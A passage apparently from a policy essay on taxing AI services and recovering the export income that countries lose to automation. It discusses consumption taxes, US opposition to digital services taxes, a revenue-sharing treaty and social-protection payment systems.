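Countries can tax the AI services that their residents buy, which makes consumption taxes more useful than taxes on profits or computing power. But the United States has resisted taxes aimed at its technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A general sales tax that treats foreign and domestic software alike would be harder to attack as discriminatory.

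Even that tax would not replace the revenue from the call centre, because the insurer buys its AI in the United States and the Philippines has no sale to tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to tax part of the largest multinationals' profits where their customers are. The plan never took effect and would not have covered this case. Recovering lost export income would take a treaty that shared revenue by population or by need, and the United States would have to agree to pay.

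People would also need a way to receive the money. Only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to an International Labour Organization figure that Anthropic cites. Governments and donors could build identity and payment systems now, before anyone agrees on who will fund the payments, and use them in the meantime for existing benefits and disaster relief.
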